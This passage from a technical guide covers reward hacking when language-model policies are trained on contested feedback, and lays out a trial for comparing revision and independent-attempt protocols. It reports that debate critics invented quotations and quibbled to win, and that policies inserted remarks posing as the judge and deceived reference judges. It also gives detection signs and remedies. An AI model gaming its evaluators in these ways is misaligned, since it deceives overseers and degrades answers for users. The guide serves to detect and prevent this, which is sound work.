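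Debate training also has its own form of reward hacking. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think this will happen unless something restrains the players, but a word limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. With the weakened judge, critics often made up quotations, and the policy's rebuttals became aggressive. Training was also slower, because only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems and the researchers had to lower the learning rate.

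The critic's incentives make debate a poor fit for differences in taste. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it earned more reward when the judge ruled against the solution. Late in training, it rarely conceded and often quibbled over the wording of the problem. A critic of business-plan reviews would also learn to attack a review that all three evaluators would have accepted. Debate is more promising for factual disputes, such as whether the sales forecast exceeds the size of the market. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics and warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions.

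### Warning signs and partial remedies

The clearest warning sign is a growing gap between the training evaluator's scores and those of a held-out evaluator, whose scores are never used in training. Wang and colleagues say reward hacking starts at the first training step where both this gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the suspect feature pass a threshold. Outside such an experiment, the developer doesn't know the true score or the feature in advance.

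The absence of a gap is weaker evidence, since the policies that Liu and colleagues trained also deceived the reference judge. A general benchmark may miss the problem too. A policy that Wang's group trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7% on a test of following instructions, while one trained without the bonus scored 33.3%. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained with the bonus scored slightly higher. A developer should therefore have people read a sample of outputs regularly, especially after scores rise suddenly.

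Longer answers are another sign, but an ambiguous one, because a longer review may cover more. The developer can compare answers to the same prompts from different stages of training and ask whether the user learns anything from the added text. The judge's explanations are also worth tracking. When Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With the weakened judge, however, responses also became shorter in debates, where accuracy held up better.

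Text that addresses the evaluator is the easiest sign to interpret. In the same runs without a critic, the policy began to insert comments written as if by the judge or another participant, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of cases. A founder who wants a business-plan review doesn't need remarks about how well the review meets its criteria, so if such remarks become more common, the policy is probably writing for the judge.

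Rising disagreement among evaluators may also be a sign that the policy is learning to trick one of them, since a trick that works on one evaluator can fail on the others. No study here tested this inference. The developer would lose this signal by letting the evaluators confer before they score.

Some changes to training can prevent or delay the decline. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell sharply late in training while the evaluator's reward kept rising. Including the known answers in the evaluator's prompt for 1% of the training questions prevented this. In creative writing and counselling, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that quality improved for much longer with penalties updated during training than with the reward model's score alone. For contested outputs, a developer could use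 the first approach on the parts that have right answers, for example by giving evaluators the correct market size for a few of the business plans.

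## Testing a protocol before adopting it

A developer can compare the two protocols on its own contested prompts before adopting one. The trial below needs about 500 such prompts (300 for training and 200 for testing) and evaluators from each disagreeing group. It assumes three groups, one that values candour, one warmth and one brevity, as in the business-plan example.

### Six sets of training data

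The team starts from one policy and trains it on six sets of answer pairs. Each set, or arm, has two answers to each of the 300 training prompts.

| | Evaluators' separate views | One merged view | Nothing from evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | Draft, then a revision with three critiques in the prompt | Draft, then a revision with one critique that settles the conflicts | Draft, then a revision after a bare request to improve it |
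| Independent attempts | Two attempts, each with three sets of criteria in the prompt | Two attempts, each with one merged set of criteria | Two attempts from the plain prompt |

The rows compare the protocols, and the first two columns test whether the policy should see the disagreement. A separate model can merge the three views into one text, which should be about as long as the three combined. Otherwise, the columns would also differ in how much guidance the policy receives.

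The last column contains the controls. Independent attempts from the plain prompt are how developers normally run the comparison protocol. Revision without feedback measures how much a second try achieves by itself. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) used the same control at inference on five benchmarks. Adding critiques from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters raised average scores by about 4 to 11 points over revision without them, with each benchmark scored on its own scale. A stricter control would replace the critiques with placebo feedback.

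Independent attempts can reflect the evaluators' disagreement if each evaluator writes down what a good answer needs before any attempt is made. The policy then sees the same criteria before both attempts. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gives a prompt template with one list of points to include and another of points to avoid. The template also tells the model not to mention the criteria, which helps keep evaluators from guessing which arm an answer came from. *RISE-RL* (2026) instead shows the policy up to five criteria that its earlier attempts at the same prompt often failed. That may train the policy better, but it would break independence here because the new attempts would depend on the old ones.

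In every arm, one evaluator from each of the three groups compares the two answers. The team then trains with DPO on each vote separately and scores both answers from the plain prompt. It keeps pairs with split votes because dropping them would leave the arms with different amounts of data.

### A filled-in budget

The budget assumes 300 tokens per prompt, 400 per answer and 60 per critique or set of criteria. It allows each evaluator four minutes to compare two answers and three minutes to write a critique or criteria. In the control arms, evaluators spend those three minutes repeating the comparison later with the answers in reverse order. These times are guesses, and annotators in the span-feedback study took about seven minutes to rank two long answers, so the team should time a few comparisons first.

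| Per arm | Revision with critiques | Revision without feedback | Attempts with criteria | Attempts from the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Tokens the policy writes | 240,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Tokens the policy reads | 354,000 | 300,000 | 288,000 | 180,000 |
| Hours comparing | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Hours writing critiques or criteria | 45 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
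| Hours repeating comparisons | 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Total evaluator hours | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |

The separate and merged arms can share the same critiques or criteria, which reduces the total for the six arms from 630 hours to 540. With six people per group, each person works 30 hours, and nobody has to judge the same prompt in two arms. People who criticise a draft should compare answers from an independent arm, so that nobody judges a revision they asked for. The team should report the additional 54,000 tokens that the merging model writes in each merged arm.

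The revision arm reads more tokens than the independent arm, even though the two are matched on tokens written. In *SimAuthor* (2026), where models wrote scientific simulators over 100 attempts, revision wrote about as many tokens as independent sampling but used about 3.8 times as many in total.

The token budget can also affect which protocol does better. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that splitting a fixed budget across several attempts helps only once each attempt has enough tokens to make progress. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), by contrast, successive refinement beat parallel sampling by 6.6 to 8.9 points at every budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Both results concern inference, but they give developers a reason to run the trial at the answer length they intend to use.

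### What to measure

Every test starts from the plain prompt, without critiques or criteria.

1. First-attempt performance and acceptance by group. Each policy answers the 200 test prompts once. Held-out evaluators, one from each group, mark each answer as acceptable or not without knowing which policy wrote it. The team reports each group's acceptance rate as well as the average. At two minutes per answer, six arms and the untrained policy take 140 hours.
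2. The gap between training and held-out evaluators. Evaluators from the training stage judge the answers to 50 of the test prompts, which takes another 35 hours. If they accept many more answers than the held-out evaluators do, the team should suspect reward hacking.
3. Regressive flips and repairs. The policy answers questions with known answers, receives a reply that only expresses doubt, and answers again. The team counts flips and repairs separately. In a separate test, the reply names the actual mistake in each wrong answer, to check that the policy still accepts good reasons.

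To measure variety, the team can use the method from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025). It draws ten answers to a prompt at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and counts how many are functionally different. Two answers count as different if a user who has read one would probably benefit from reading the other. A small classifier makes that judgment. It matched human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs, but with so few pairs, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

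*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that what makes two answers different depends on the task. For business-plan reviews, two answers might count as the same if they identify the same main faults and give the same advice. The team should label about 100 of its own answer pairs to check that the classifier agrees with those labels.

More varied answers aren't always better, so the team should also rate the quality of the ten answers. In *NoveltyBench*, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.7 different answers out of ten, the most of the 20 models, but scored lower than Gemma 2 2B on a measure that combines variety with quality.

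*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) measured hedging by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how decisive a passage sounds, from 0 to 1. The ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.88 for short statements but only 0.63 for longer texts, so they are better suited to comparing averages over many answers than to judging a single review.

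The rating instructions also give the maximum score to an answer that avoids the question. A policy that learned to say "there isn't enough information" would be rated perfectly decisive, so the team must count non-answers separately. The team should also count capitulation separately. The rating scale in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) does this by giving no hedging points for simply telling the other person they are right.

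Hedging is appropriate when the facts are uncertain, so a lower decisiveness score isn't always a problem. To test for unjustified hedging, the team can plant one definite error in each of 50 business plans, such as forecast sales larger than the whole market. The team then records whether each review states the error, hedges about it or omits it, and rates the decisiveness of only the sentences about that error.

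### How many answers

Suppose the current policy gives up 10% of its right answers when challenged, and the team wants to detect a fall to 5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For two independent sets of answers, the number needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.09 + 0.0475)}{0.05^2} \approx 430.$$

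Only initially right answers count, so if the policy gets 70% right, the test needs about 620 questions. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 initially right answers per arm, which is probably too many for a small team.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. This removes some of the noise, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. About 310 questions that both policies initially answer correctly are enough if flips in the two arms have a correlation of 0.3.

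Asking the same question repeatedly helps much less than adding questions. With ten answers to each of 43 questions and a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same question, the 430 answers are worth 430 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 116, independent ones.

Six arms also allow 15 pairwise comparisons, some of which may look significant by chance, so the team should choose a few in advance. With four planned comparisons, Holm's correction sets the strictest threshold at 1.25%, which raises the requirement from 430 to about 610. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that does these power calculations, paired tests and corrections.

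The human judgments are less precise. With 200 answers per arm and acceptance near 50%, the trial can reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more in one group's acceptance rate. It could easily miss a 10-point loss among the evaluators who want candour.

### Why to train each arm several times

These calculations measure how well the team knows the two policies it trained. To compare the protocols, the team also needs to know how much the result would change if it trained again with a different random seed, which sets the order of the data, among other things.

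In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned one model three times on the same Greek data, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or method they had measured from single runs, and it undermined five conclusions they had already written down.

The spread between runs varies widely across settings. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 2.3 points over five DPO runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports only 0.3 to 0.5 points over three runs. An average can also hide larger differences. In *CaveBench* (2026), two runs of one preference method differed by 2.5 points overall but by 6.5 points on one subset. Behaviour also varies with the seed. In the most extreme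 case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

Suppose two protocols are equally good, and the flip rate for each averages 10% but varies between training runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the team trains one model with each protocol and tests 430 initially right answers for each, a significance test that ignores this variation will give a false positive about 25% of the time instead of 5%.

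To detect a difference of $\Delta$ between two arms, the team needs about $2\left((z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma/\Delta\right)^2$ runs in each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. A five-point difference requires four runs per arm if $\sigma$ is 2.3 and 13 if it is 4.4, the value Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when that number is small, so five per arm is a reasonable start. Each run uses only 300 pairs, so 30 runs should cost much less than the evaluators' time.

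The team applies the full set of automatic tests to every run, and human evaluators assess each run's answers to 40 of the 200 prompts. The team then calculates each run's flip rate and compares the five rates in one arm with the five in another.

### From results to actions

The team should agree on the actions before it sees the results. If several rows apply, a row for harm should take priority over a row for a gain.

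| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The second attempt improves but the first doesn't | Use the policy only where it will get feedback. Otherwise, train more strongly on good revisions from the plain prompt. |
| Average acceptance rises but one group's falls | Don't adopt the policy. Try a different rule for combining verdicts, or have the policy ask users what they want. |
| Revision with critiques does no better than revision without them | Stop collecting critiques, or check whether the policy acts on them. |
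| Attempts with criteria do as well as revision with critiques | Use criteria, which evaluators can write before any draft exists and reuse for new attempts at the same prompt. |
| Separate views do better than merged ones | Show the policy the disagreement. |
| Merged views do better than separate ones | Merge the views, and check that no group's concerns disappear. |
| Flips and repairs both fall | Check the test with valid corrections. If repairs fell there too, the policy has become stubborn, so add training examples in which the criticism is right. |
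| Training evaluators accept more answers but held-out evaluators don't | Go back to an earlier checkpoint and change the evaluators. |
| Acceptance rises but planted faults are hedged or missing | Don't adopt the policy. Reward clear statements of serious faults separately. |
| Acceptance rises but variety falls | Read the ten answers to several prompts. Adopt the policy only if the lost variety consisted of worse answers. |
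| The estimate is too uncertain to rule out a useful gain or a serious loss | Keep the current protocol and add runs or prompts. |

The last result is quite likely in a small trial, and it isn't evidence that the protocols are equally good. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) handles a similar result well. In its 40-case pilot, a multi-agent system scored 6.5 points higher than a single agent with a matched token budget. The paper reports the comparison as inconclusive under a rule set in advance, because 40 cases were too few to rule out the budget as the explanation.
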